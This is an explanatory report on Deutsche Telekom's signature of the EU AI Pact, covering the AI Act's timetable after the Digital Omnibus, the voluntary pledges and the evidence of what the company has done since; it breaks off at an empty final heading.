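# Deutsche Telekom and the voluntary pledges of the EU AI Pact

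## What is the AI Pact, and how did Deutsche Telekom come to sign it?

The AI Pact is a voluntary European Commission scheme that helps organisations prepare for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, before its rules apply to them. As part of the scheme, companies can sign a set of pledges. Deutsche Telekom was in the first group of companies to sign, on 25 September 2024.

Deutsche Telekom is a telecommunications group based in Bonn, Germany. On its digital ethics web page, the company says its principles apply whenever it develops, uses or distributes digital technologies, including AI. The AI Act sets different duties for those who build AI systems and those who use them, so a company that does both has to consider both sets of duties.

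### What the AI Act regulates

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to their risk, which depends largely on what they are used for. *AI Act*, the Commission's online overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The law bans some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. It allows high-risk systems under strict conditions. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most AI poses little or no risk, and the Act leaves it largely unregulated.

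A high-risk AI system is one whose use can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) describes two ways a system can fall into this category. The first is through product safety, when AI is a safety component of a regulated product or is itself such a product. The Commission's example is robot-assisted surgery. The second is through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the law, which includes CV-sorting software for recruitment and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. Recruitment is the most obvious case for a telecoms group, since any large employer may use such software.

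The Act's two main roles are provider and deployer, and the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces their legal definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

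The roles apply to each system separately. An operator that buys CV-sorting software for its personnel department is a deployer of that software. If the same operator commissions a customer chatbot and offers it under its own brand, it is the chatbot's provider. "Putting into service" also covers supply for a company's own use, so an operator that builds a tool for its own staff is both provider and deployer. Someone who only passes on another company's system is a distributor, a separately defined role.

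### The timetable, before and after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act applies in stages. When Deutsche Telekom signed the Pact, the first rules were a little over four months away and the main body of high-risk rules about 22 months away. Covington (2024), a law firm, described the Pact as the Commission's response to this gap, with industry taking voluntary steps before the legal duties applied.

Since then the EU has moved some of the dates by amending the AI Act. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June, according to the adopted text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament's research note gives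 29 May as the date both institutions adopted the act, which conflicts with the dates in the act itself. The two institutions signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication (White & Case, a law firm, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The EU's legal database lists it as in force under the number 2026/1744.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* takes the amendments into account. Set against an earlier European Commission version of the same timeline, it shows what moved:

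| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but with a softer duty since 27 July 2026 |
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; additional bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models (models fit for many different tasks) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except for some content generators already on the market, which had until 2 December 2026 |
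| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rule on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI systems competently and recognise their risks, kept its date, but its wording changed. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Under the new text, they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Enforcement of the literacy and transparency rules began on 2 August 2026.

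The transparency exception covers only the duty to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as AI-generated, and only for providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. They received four extra months to comply, until 2 December 2026.

The high-risk rules were delayed the longest, by 16 months for the Annex III uses and by a year for regulated products. In the recitals of the amending act, the European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that are to supervise the law. According to the European Parliament's note, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

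Two details of the amendment are relevant to telecoms companies. The European Union clarified that a product does not count as high-risk under the product route if it needs outside testing solely because of risks such as radio interference that do not affect health or safety. Legislators also kept an exemption for older systems and tied it to the new dates. A high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore introduce a recruitment tool in mid-2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules by not changing its design significantly. Data protection and employment law would still apply, but a voluntary pledge might be the company's only commitment to the AI Act's standards for that tool.

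The amendment delayed the Annex III rules from about 22 months after Deutsche Telekom and the other first signatories signed the pact to about 38 months after. AI literacy became a legal duty just four months after they had promised to promote it.

### From Breton's idea to the signing

Thierry Breton, then the EU's Commissioner for the Internal Market, announced the plan for an AI Pact in May 2023, before Parliament and the member states had agreed on the AI Act. *Preparing for AI Act*, from heise online, calls the Pact his flagship project and reports his argument that no time should be lost in the AI race. Breton said Google was the first provider he discussed it with.

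The Commission issued its first call for interest in November 2023. About 700 companies responded, according to Kroet in *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories*. The Commission published further details on 6 May 2024. With European elections due in June, it also encouraged organisations to act early on critical parts of the Act to curb misuse of AI before the vote, according to Covington.

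The AI Office, the European Commission department that runs the Pact and supervises parts of the AI Act, drafted the pledges and sent them to interested organisations for comment. The Commission says the final version reflects their feedback. Companies could therefore influence the wording of promises they would later make. This is a sensible way to get workable commitments, but it also gives future signatories a say in how demanding those commitments are.

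On 25 September 2024 the Commission gathered industry representatives in Brussels to celebrate the first signatures. Breton had resigned by then, and heise online wrote that it was unclear whether the next Commission would attach much importance to his project.

### An open network and a set of pledges

The Commission divides the Pact into two pillars. Pillar I is a network open to anyone with an interest in the AI Act, including companies, charities, academics and civil servants. Members do not have to promise to change anything. They attend webinars held by the AI Office and exchange practices and internal policies, some of which the AI Office may publish. The AI Office also learns where organisations are having trouble with the Act.

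Pillar II is for companies that provide or deploy AI systems. They sign what the European Commission calls "declarations of engagement", which list actions they plan or have already begun, with a timeline. Every signatory makes three core pledges, on AI governance, the mapping of high-risk systems and AI literacy, and may add others. The declarations create no legal obligation. Companies can sign until the AI Act fully applies, in August 2028 under the amended timetable.

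Both parts are called the AI Pact, so a company could say it "joined the AI Pact" after registering for a webinar. Deutsche Telekom writes on its digital ethics page that on 25 September 2024 "we joined the EU Commission's AI Pact". This refers to Pillar II, because the date is that of the signing event, the sentence appears under the heading of the company's voluntary commitments, and the European Commission lists Deutsche Telekom among the companies that have signed the pledges. It is not clear from either source whether the company had also been active in the network beforehand and had commented on the draft pledges.

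Deutsche Telekom was on the Commission's list a day after the event, according to a press report by Wood (2024), *EU targets smooth transition to AI Act with voluntary pact*. The report is needed to show that the company was among the first to sign, because the Commission's list gives no dates and the Commission keeps adding names.

### The first signatories

Around 115 companies were in the first group of signatories, according to heise online, or roughly one in six of the 700 that had shown interest. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) gives no exact figure. The group ranged from small and medium-sized firms to multinationals, in sectors such as healthcare, banking, cars and aeronautics. It included developers of large AI models, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the German company Aleph Alpha, as well as industrial companies such as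 Airbus and Porsche.

Wood counted six telecoms operators: Deutsche Telekom, Orange of France, Telefónica of Spain, TIM of Italy, Vodafone of the United Kingdom and Telenor of Norway. Vodafone and Telenor have their headquarters outside the EU, but the AI Act also applies to foreign companies that put AI systems on the EU market or whose systems produce output for use there. Several of Europe's largest operators signed on the same day, so signing did little to set Deutsche Telekom apart from its competitors, and not signing would have drawn more attention.

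Among the other signatories, the network equipment maker Nokia told Wood that it had set up a programme to strengthen its internal AI processes, and Kroet quotes statements from OpenAI and Snap. Neither article includes a statement by Deutsche Telekom, nor does heise online's report or the Commission's press release. The company may have put out its own announcement that these reporters did not use, but none of these sources gives its reasons for signing.

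In its later account, Deutsche Telekom presents the Pact as a way to "underline our commitment to the responsible use of AI" and lists it after measures of its own that date back to 2018. By this account, signing confirmed a course the company was already on. That would fit the Commission's offer of more visibility and credibility for safeguards that companies had put in place. heise online suggests that companies often enter agreements of this sort in the hope of avoiding stricter rules and sanctions. That explains this case less well, because the AI Act had already been in force for eight weeks and signing the Pact exempted nobody from it.

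## What did signing commit Deutsche Telekom to?

Deutsche Telekom committed to at least the three core pledges, which cover AI governance, mapping high-risk systems and AI literacy. The pledge text, which the AI Office (2024) issued in September 2024, also contains 17 optional pledges. No public source shows whether the company took on any of them.

Each pledge commits signatories only to "make best efforts to meet or contribute to" it, so a company that tries seriously but falls short has kept its word. "Contribute to" covers organisations that cannot meet a commitment themselves because of their place in the supply chain. For instance, a company that buys its software usually cannot redesign it, but it can press the vendor to do so.

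### The three core pledges

The governance strategy is meant to encourage the use of AI in the organisation and to work towards future compliance with the AI Act. The first aim is a business goal rather than a safeguard. The Act contains no general duty to have such a strategy. Its nearest equivalent is Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. The pledge therefore goes slightly further than the law for a company that only deploys AI, but it is easy to keep because the AI Office set no minimum content for the strategy and did not ask companies to publish it.

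The mapping pledge covers AI systems that a company provides or deploys in areas the Act would treat as high-risk. The Act does not separately require companies to map these systems, but they cannot follow the high-risk rules without knowing which systems the rules cover. Even if a provider concludes that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, it must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form, according to the law firm Cooley.

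Here the AI Office qualified the commitment with "to the extent feasible" as well as best efforts. This could excuse a large group for leaving out AI features inside purchased software, which are probably the hardest to find. The AI Office also invited companies to sign whether or not they had high-risk systems at the time, so Deutsche Telekom's signature does not show that it had any.

The literacy pledge anticipates Article 4 of the Act and shares much of its wording. Signatories promise to promote AI awareness and literacy among their staff and others who deal with AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors. They are to consider what these people already know, where they will use the systems and whom the systems affect. The main difference is that signatories promise only to *promote* literacy, whereas the original Article 4 used the word *ensure*.

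The softer wording of the Digital Omnibus has largely closed that gap. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), strict obligations did not suit every type of company and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. Deutsche Telekom also benefits from the change, though it is not a small firm.

Deutsche Telekom's summary makes the pledges sound firmer than they are. On its compliance web page, *The EU AI Act at Telekom*, the mapping pledge becomes "systematically identifying" high-risk systems and the literacy pledge covers "all employees". The page omits the qualifiers about best efforts and feasibility, as well as the contractors and other outsiders whom the literacy pledge includes. The European Commission's online summary also omits the qualifiers, so readers need the pledge text to see how much leeway signatories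 have.

### The optional pledges

A signatory can take on all, some or none of the optional pledges, and can add more later. The AI Office wrote ten pledges for organisations that develop AI systems and seven for organisations that deploy them. According to the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, 63% of signatories are both providers and deployers, and these can choose from both groups.

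| Subject | Developers (ten pledges) | Deployers (seven pledges) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; adopt policies to mitigate risks | Map foreseeable risks to the fundamental rights of people affected |
| Human oversight | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems |
| Data | Develop policies for high-quality training, validation and testing data | – |
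| Traceability | Build in logging features | – |
| Instructions | Tell deployers about proper use, limits and risks | – |
| Contact with people | Design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
| Technical marking | Make AI-generated content detectable, for example by watermarks | – |
| Visible labels on content, including deepfakes | Give deployers the means to label it | Label it |
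| Visible labels on public-interest text | Give deployers the means to label it | Label it |
| Adverse decisions | – | Explain them to the people affected |
| Workplace | – | Inform workers' representatives and affected workers |

Some of these pledges are looser than the duties they anticipate. *Article 26*, the European Commission's online copy of the rules for deployers of high-risk systems, requires companies to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The corresponding pledge requires only "concrete measures" of the company's choosing. Having a junior recruiter click through a list of results might count as such a measure, but it would be hard to defend under Article 26.

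The workplace pledge differs from Article 26 in timing and scope. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers *before* using a high-risk system at work. Signatories promise to do so "when deploying relevant AI systems", which allows later notice but could cover more systems.

The pledge to explain adverse decisions is in some respects wider than the law. In the European Commission's *Article 86*, people have a right to *obtain* an explanation when a company bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them. The explanation covers the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A signatory promises to give people an explanation, apparently without waiting for a request, even when AI only prepared or recommended the decision.

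The labelling pledges exempt AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication. A company press release that AI drafted and an editor checked would normally go out without a label.

The AI Office qualified every optional pledge with the conditions "where relevant in light of future obligations" and "to the extent feasible". A company could cite the first condition to argue that it owes no more than the Act will eventually require, even where the pledge is broader. On that reading, the optional pledges mainly commit companies to meeting the Act's requirements early.

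The 17 pledges bring forward only some of the AI Act's obligations, so a company that kept them all would still have compliance work to do. The deployer pledges leave out the Article 26 duties to suspend a system that appears dangerous, report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months. The developer pledges do not mention cybersecurity or the conformity assessment that high-risk systems need before they go on the market.

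The AI Office also excluded requirements for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind many chatbots, because separate codes of practice were to cover most of those requirements. The exclusion applies only to the models, so a telecoms company that builds a customer chatbot on another firm's model can still make pledges about the chatbot.

### How long the pledges last

The pledges run from the day a company submits them until the relevant provisions of the AI Act apply and legal duties replace them. When the EU postponed parts of the Act, it also extended some of the pledges, and companies did not have to sign again.

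The table uses 25 September 2024 as Deutsche Telekom's starting date and rounds to whole months. The rows on optional pledges apply only if the company chose those pledges.

| Pledge | Original length | Length after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (core) | 4 months | 4 months, to 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI; visible labels (optional) | 22 months | 22 months, to 2 August 2026 |
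| Technical marking of AI-generated content (optional) | 22 months | 22 months, or 26 for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| Mapping (core) and most high-risk pledges (optional), for Annex III uses such as recruitment | 22 months | 38 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| The same pledges, for AI in regulated products | 34 months | 46 months, to 2 August 2028 |

No single provision of the Act matches the governance strategy, so its end date is open to interpretation. August 2028 is the most natural date, because the strategy is meant to achieve compliance with the whole Act.

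The pledge to explain adverse decisions is also hard to date. *Article 86*, a page on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation. That fits the amendment, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. A company could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027, in which case the pledge would still be running.

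By early December 2026, legal requirements under the AI Act had replaced the pledges on AI literacy and transparency. The remaining pledges mainly concern high-risk systems, where a signatory's voluntary commitment still takes the place of the Act's requirements.

### A hypothetical telecoms company

Suppose a telecoms company signed on the same day as Deutsche Telekom and took on all the optional pledges. It offers a customer-service chatbot under its own brand, built on another firm's language model, and ranks job applicants with a tool it bought.

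The company is both provider and deployer of the chatbot. Under its governance strategy, it would decide who is responsible for the system. In its mapping, it would probably classify the chatbot as not high-risk, because Annex III does not list answering questions about bills and faults. That could change if the chatbot also assessed customers' creditworthiness. The literacy pledge would cover the employees who maintain the chatbot and, if the company outsources its call centre, the contractor's agents who take over difficult conversations.

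Under the optional pledges, the company would design the chatbot to identify itself as a machine and would check that customers receive that notice, including on the telephone. It would also make the chatbot's output detectable as AI-generated. It would not need to add the label for public-interest text to each answer, because a private reply to a customer is not published to inform the public. Since 2 August 2026, the law has required the notice to customers regardless of the pledges.

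The recruitment tool raises more serious questions because it falls under Annex III. In its guidance, the European Commission classifies applicant-ranking tools as high-risk even if recruiters can override them, because the scores are a primary input to recruiters' decisions. Tools that only schedule interviews are not high-risk. A thorough mapping would record both kinds of recruitment tool and explain why only the ranking tool is high-risk.

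As the deployer of the ranking tool, the company would check whether the tool disadvantages groups such as women or disabled applicants, and assign people to oversee it. The company would also explain to rejected applicants how the tool contributed to the decision, and inform the works council and affected workers. The pledges on training data and logging fall mainly to the vendor, although the company could contribute by making them a condition of purchase.

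If the same company had signed only the core pledges, it would have to identify the ranking tool as high-risk and promote AI literacy among its recruiters. It would not have promised to give rejected applicants an explanation or to notify the works council. Data protection and employment law might require it to do some of this anyway, but the AI Act's duty to inform workers does not begin until December 2027.

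### Which optional pledges did Deutsche Telekom choose?

Deutsche Telekom's public statements do not show whether it committed to more than the Pact's three core pledges. The current version of its page on the AI Act and an earlier one name only those three. Both describe the Pact in general, introducing the pledges as the minimum that participating companies "voluntarily commit to".

Signatories agree to let the AI Office publish the commitments they intend to meet. However, the Commission's public list gives only company names, as did a Swedish-language copy from April 2025, the European Commission's *AI-pakten*. Non-exhaustive searches in English and German found no individual declaration by Deutsche Telekom and no list matching companies to their chosen pledges.

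At the signing, the European Commission (2024) reported that more than half of the signatories had made additional pledges, and it later gave the same share for a list of more than 230 companies. Around a hundred companies may therefore have made only the core pledges, and Deutsche Telekom could be in either group.

Deutsche Telekom's existing practices also don't show whether it made any of the optional pledges. *Shape, take responsibility, act* reports that the company's 2018 ethical guidelines already required that customers always know whether they are dealing with AI or a person. One of the optional pledges closely resembles this rule and would have been easy to take on. But the guidelines are six years older than the Pact, and a company can follow a practice without pledging it. The company's page about its AI Act compliance mentions no extra pledges, which is weak evidence that it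 made none, since it would have had good reason to mention them there.

A report on results could also have shown what Deutsche Telekom committed to. Signatories agree to report twelve months after the publication of their commitments, although the AI Office specified no format and no penalty for failing to report. The Commission later described this as an invitation to report publicly at an event on 15 December 2025, nearly 15 months after Deutsche Telekom signed. The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) counted 105 reports but did not name the companies that sent them. Deutsche Telekom could still publish its declaration, and so could the AI Office, which already has signatories' consent.

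## What has Deutsche Telekom reported doing since?

Since signing, Deutsche Telekom has reported on a team that implements the AI Act, a search for prohibited AI systems and a large training programme. These measures roughly match the three core pledges. The largest gap is in mapping high-risk systems, which the company's AI Act page neither lists nor counts. The page presents the pledges as background and describes the company's measures separately, so matching them is a matter of interpretation.

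### Governance

The clearest account of the company's plans comes from Maike Scholz, who leads its digital ethics team. Scholz (2024), in *Von Hashtags zu Handlungen* ("From hashtags to actions"), a slide presentation, set three targets:

- meet the rules on prohibited practices by the end of December 2024
- implement the Act's requirements across the group by July 2025
- build an integrated AI governance tool by mid-2026

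Each target falls shortly before a date on which part of the Act was due to apply.

A cross-segment team of experts is responsible for implementing the Act. On its digital ethics page, Deutsche Telekom also names a steering authority, a technical authority and a regulatory authority, which together run AI governance in the group. It does not explain there who belongs to these bodies or which has the final say.

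Scholz provides some detail, describing a "three lines of defence" model, which is common in large companies. The business units that build or use an AI system carry out the requirements. Compliance, data protection, security and risk management advise and monitor them. Internal auditors independently check whether the controls work, with outside auditors where necessary. A steering committee on digital ethics represents the subject at management board level.

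The governance pledge has no minimum content, so a plan with deadlines and responsible functions would probably be enough to keep it. It is less clear whether the company met its July 2025 target, because its AI Act page describes the structure but does not report that the work is complete.

The main control on individual systems is the Digital Trust Assessment, which every technology, product or platform that the company uses or sells must undergo. The company previously called it the Privacy and Security Assessment. It was already compulsory for AI systems under Deutsche Telekom's *KI Manifest* (2022), an agreement between the company and its group works council. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Risks and opportunities*, a chapter of the 2025 annual report, the assessment works as follows:

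1. A unit that wants to introduce a new AI solution must start the assessment, which is fully digital.
2. The software automatically assigns the data protection and security requirements that are relevant to the project. For AI, these include a separate data protection requirement and the Digital Ethics Assessment.
3. The responsible units work through the requirements, which also cover particular uses such as generative AI and profiling.
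4. The process evaluates and documents the risks of the data processing, which also meets the GDPR's requirement for a privacy impact assessment.

In the ethics part, staff check a project against the company's nine AI guidelines, which include clear responsibility, transparency towards customers and the ability to intervene in a system. According to Detecon's *Digital ethics framework for Deutsche Telekom*, an undated case study by the group's own consultancy, data scientists and product managers also use self-assessment tools to analyse technical risks. Self-assessment is quick, but people who want to launch a system may not describe its risks candidly, so the checks by compliance and data protection staff matter. Detecon also advertises a reduction in compliance risks of up to 50%, but this is an expert estimate, not a measured result.

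None of these accounts gives the number of systems the company has assessed, changed or refused. They show that a process exists, but not how strict it is.

In 2026 Deutsche Telekom wrote that it was gradually integrating its rules for classifying and assessing AI systems into the Digital Trust Assessment, which guides users through the requirements for their particular use of AI. This sounds like the governance tool that Scholz planned for mid-2026, which would mean that the tool is in use but unfinished.

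The company has also extended its controls to AI agents, which can take actions in other software as well as answer questions. Deutsche Telekom's *Medienbriefing KI & Ethik*, a September 2026 press briefing, describes a security concept introduced that March. It gives agents digital identities, limits what they can read, write or pass on, and provides for monitoring of unusual behaviour. On human oversight, the briefing cautions that someone who clicks through thousands of approvals a day may have only nominal control.

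Deutsche Telekom also says in the governance chapter of its *Corporate Responsibility Report 2025* that suppliers who accept its code of conduct must document their AI processes and disclose them on request. A responsible person must be able to stop the suppliers' AI systems at any time. These requirements could help the company with mapping by giving staff a basis for asking vendors about AI features in purchased software.

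### Mapping

Deutsche Telekom says it reviewed all its AI applications across the EU for prohibited systems, and calls the review a key milestone. It found "no indication" that it uses prohibited AI or that its products contain it. Scholz had aimed to meet the rules on prohibited AI by the end of 2024, and Deutsche Telekom reported the result in the 2025 version of its AI Act page. The company calls the review timely but does not give its exact date, its method or the number of applications reviewed.

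The result also does not cover the bans that the Digital Omnibus added later, because the company had finished the review by 2025.

More importantly, a company can have no prohibited systems and still have dozens of high-risk ones, so a search for prohibited systems doesn't replace a map of high-risk ones. The search would normally find software that reads employees' emotions at work, but it would miss software that ranks job applicants, which is high-risk but not prohibited.

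Both exercises start with an inventory of the AI in use. If Deutsche Telekom really reviewed all its applications in the EU, it had much of the material for a map. It also says its assessment process includes rules for classifying AI systems. It may well have an internal map, and the pledge does not require it to publish one. But Deutsche Telekom does not say in either version of its AI Act page that the mapping is finished or how many high-risk systems it found. In the September 2026 briefing, it says in general terms that many AI systems will not count as high-risk.

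High-risk systems are most likely to be in personnel software. Scholz included Eightfold, a recruitment and talent-management platform, in an overview of AI at the company. The *Employee development* chapter of Deutsche Telekom's 2025 corporate responsibility report describes another platform, "growth hub". It uses AI, covers recruiting, skill management and talent management, and gives employees personalised suggestions for jobs, projects and training. It had 110,000 registered users when it officially launched in November 2025.

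The chapter does not give enough detail to tell whether growth hub is high-risk. Suggesting a course to an employee probably would not make it high-risk, but ranking candidates for a vacancy would. The answer matters for the mapping pledge, which applies now, even though the Act could exempt the platform as an older system.

The works council manifesto contains the closest thing to a published mapping method. It requires the profile of any AI system that affects employees to describe the system's data sources, the model and how far it can draw conclusions on its own, and to propose a risk class with reasons. Deutsche Telekom and the works council agreed to test five existing systems to work out how to assign these classes. A joint group, with four permanent members from each side, advises on systems that pose a high risk to employees and gives its own classification if the two sides disagree.

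This procedure is more demanding than the Pact's mapping pledge because employee representatives can challenge the result. It is also narrower, since it leaves out systems that affect only customers, and the company says the manifesto provides a framework for its German units. The risk classes are the company's own and need not match those in the AI Act. The manifesto sets out plans, so it does not report the results of the five tests.

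### AI literacy

Deutsche Telekom has published more figures on training than on either of the other pledges. It has offered AI training since 2018. The training now includes e-learning on the AI Act, a game called "Digitale Ethik in Aktion" (Digital ethics in action) and prompt-a-thons, in which employees use generative AI to solve problems from their own departments.

The participation figures come from several Deutsche Telekom publications and do not all measure the same thing. These sources include Scholz's slides, the chapter on employee development, the company's general article on its use of AI, *Digital experts in the Group* and *Training in the Group*.

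| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over 85,000 | Participants in training on generative AI |
| Up to September 2024 | Around 90,000 | Employees who had acquired AI-related skills |
| 2025 | Around 30,000 | Participations in prompting formats, or employees trained, depending on the publication |
| 2025 | 52,000 | Participations in sessions led by colleagues, either on AI alone or on all subjects |
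| Up to the 2025 reporting | Over 101,000 | Participations in AI training formats |

One employee who attends five events counts as five participations, so the 90,000 employees in 2024 and the 101,000 participations about a year later do not show that 11,000 more people received training. The figure of 52,000 is also unreliable, because Deutsche Telekom applies it to sessions on AI "alone" in one passage of its chapter on employee development and to the whole programme of more than 6,500 sessions in another.

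Even on the more generous reading, the 2025 figure covers a minority of staff. The company's data on training days imply a workforce of about 131,000 full-time equivalents outside its American subsidiary, T-Mobile US. If all 30,000 people belonged to that workforce, they were a little under a quarter of it. Others were trained in earlier years, so the share with some AI training is probably much higher.

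The figures are also weak evidence of whether employees understand the risks of AI. In 2025 the company focused on training in prompting and AI tools, and on courses for particular jobs. Such training can cover risks, but its main purpose is to make people more productive. The e-learning on the AI Act is closer to the pledge's subject, but the company's training pages don't show how many employees have taken it.

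Deutsche Telekom describes its approach to learning as voluntary, but training on data protection and information security is compulsory every two years outside T-Mobile US. The company reports that more than 80% of employees passed this training at the first attempt in 2025, so it can measure completion and results when it makes a course compulsory. Voluntary AI courses are compatible with a pledge to promote literacy, but they may miss the people who most need them, such as a recruiter who uses an AI ranking every day but has no interest in the technology.

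The company's own targets go further than the pledge. It wants all employees outside T-Mobile US to have the skills to use AI confidently and responsibly, and 90% of them to use AI tools regularly.

Employees can also use the AI ICARE Check, a self-test for decisions about AI. It is adapted from a general compliance test and has five questions, one for each letter of ICARE. Employees ask themselves whether they are informed about the application, whether its use is compliant, whether they are ready to be accountable for it, whether they would regret the decision if it appeared in a newspaper, and how they would act if it affected someone they care about. One of the more detailed prompts is whether the company has approved the AI for internal use. The test is a useful reminder, but the sources give no figures on its use.

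### Where T-Mobile US stands

Most of these measures do not extend to T-Mobile US. Deutsche Telekom's AI guidelines and training targets exclude the subsidiary, and the review for prohibited AI covered only the EU. T-Mobile US has its own Responsible AI Policy and Guidelines. In *ESRS 2*, the general part of its sustainability statement, Deutsche Telekom explains that it runs the American business on a decentralised basis and presents the subsidiary's policies separately where necessary.

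This leaves out T-Mobile US, which employed roughly three in ten of the group's workers in 2023. Scholz gives a worldwide workforce of 199,652 at the end of that year, of which about 138,000 full-time equivalents were outside the subsidiary, based on that year's training data.

None of these publications states whether Deutsche Telekom's signature of the Pact covers T-Mobile US. This may matter little in practice, because the AI Act applies to T-Mobile US only where its AI systems or their output reach the EU. It does matter when Deutsche Telekom describes its measures as "group-wide", because that term often excludes T-Mobile US.

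### What the signature added

Much of what Deutsche Telekom presents as responsible AI predates the Pact. The table separates the older measures from those that appeared around or after the signing on 25 September 2024.

| Measure | Date | Relation to the signing |
|---|---|---|
| AI guidelines | 2018 | Before; still in force |
| AI training | Since 2018 | Before; continued and expanded |
| Digital Ethics Assessment | 2020 | Before; still in use |
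| Works council manifesto | 21 October 2022 | Before |
| AI Competence Center, which advises teams on using AI | 2023 | Before |
| Review for prohibited AI | Target of end-2024; result published in 2025 | Result reported after |
| E-learning on the AI Act | On the company's website in 2025 | Probably after |
| AI ICARE Check | On the company's website in 2025 | Unclear |
| Security concept for AI agents | March 2026 | After |
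| AI rules integrated into the Digital Trust Assessment | 2026, in progress | After |

The company sometimes gives the manifesto's date as 2023, but the signed text is dated 2022. The e-learning course on the AI Act is probably new, since Scholz's 2024 list of courses includes one on digital ethics but none on the Act.

The newer measures may not have resulted from the Pact. Scholz's three targets follow the Act's original timetable, and the reasons given for AI governance include meeting legal requirements and avoiding liability. Scholz also noted that 1% of the group's 2023 revenue was €1.12 billion, which matters because the Act ties its maximum fines to turnover. The slides do not mention the Pact. Their cover is dated 21 June 2024 and their footers 24 October 2024, so the plan may predate the signature.

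A comparison of the two versions of the company's AI Act page supports the same conclusion. In 2026 the company removed the timetable, whose dates for high-risk systems the Digital Omnibus had postponed. It also renamed the assessment, added the passage about integrating the AI rules, and dropped the ICARE Check, although the September briefing still mentions the check. The description of the Pact and the result of the review stayed essentially the same. The company added no progress report on mapping, even though the postponement had made that pledge more important.

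Deutsche Telekom's *Corporate Responsibility Report 2025* also gives the AI Pact little prominence. The governance chapter's list of memberships and cooperations includes two other voluntary initiatives, the UN Global Compact and the Climate Neutral Data Center Pact, but not the AI Pact. The report's milestones also omit the AI Pact, though they include joining the Global Compact in 2000. The regulatory risks section of the company's annual report covers telecoms, spectrum and media law but does not name the AI Act.

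Deutsche Telekom has reported publicly on other voluntary commitments. Its corporate responsibility report also serves as its progress report to the UN Global Compact. Its *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2023) covers its measures under a German code for corporate digital responsibility. A similar document for the AI Pact, such as the twelve-month report that signatories agree to make, would need to cover only the three core pledges and any optional ones.

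## How much is a voluntary pledge of this kind worth?

Signing the AI Pact shows that a company was willing to promise publicly that it would prepare early. It is weak evidence that the company did the work, because nobody outside the company has to check. Critics have raised this objection and three others, all about the Pact as a whole. None of the critics cited here directs them at Deutsche Telekom.

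### No penalty and no outside check

A company that breaks its pledges faces no penalty, as TechRadar's *Some of the world's biggest tech firms have signed up* points out. The pledge text also does not name anyone to verify what signatories do. The EU AI Office relies on a report from each company after twelve months and lets companies tell the public "in general terms" how they intend to proceed. A signatory can satisfy both provisions by describing its own work.

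Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe how voluntary schemes can fail. A company may claim to take part but ignore the recommendations, follow only some of them, or act in ways outsiders cannot verify. The public may then believe the company has taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

The main reply is that the Pact only covers the period until the AI Act applies, and the Act carries fines. This was more convincing in 2024, when the main high-risk rules were less than two years away, than it is now that the EU has postponed them. Wang and colleagues also see advantages in voluntary measures, which let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than minimising their legal risk. Companies may also be franker with a regulator about their difficulties if an admission cannot lead to a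 fine, although this is hard to test while their reports remain unpublished.

### Did the drafting weaken the pledges?

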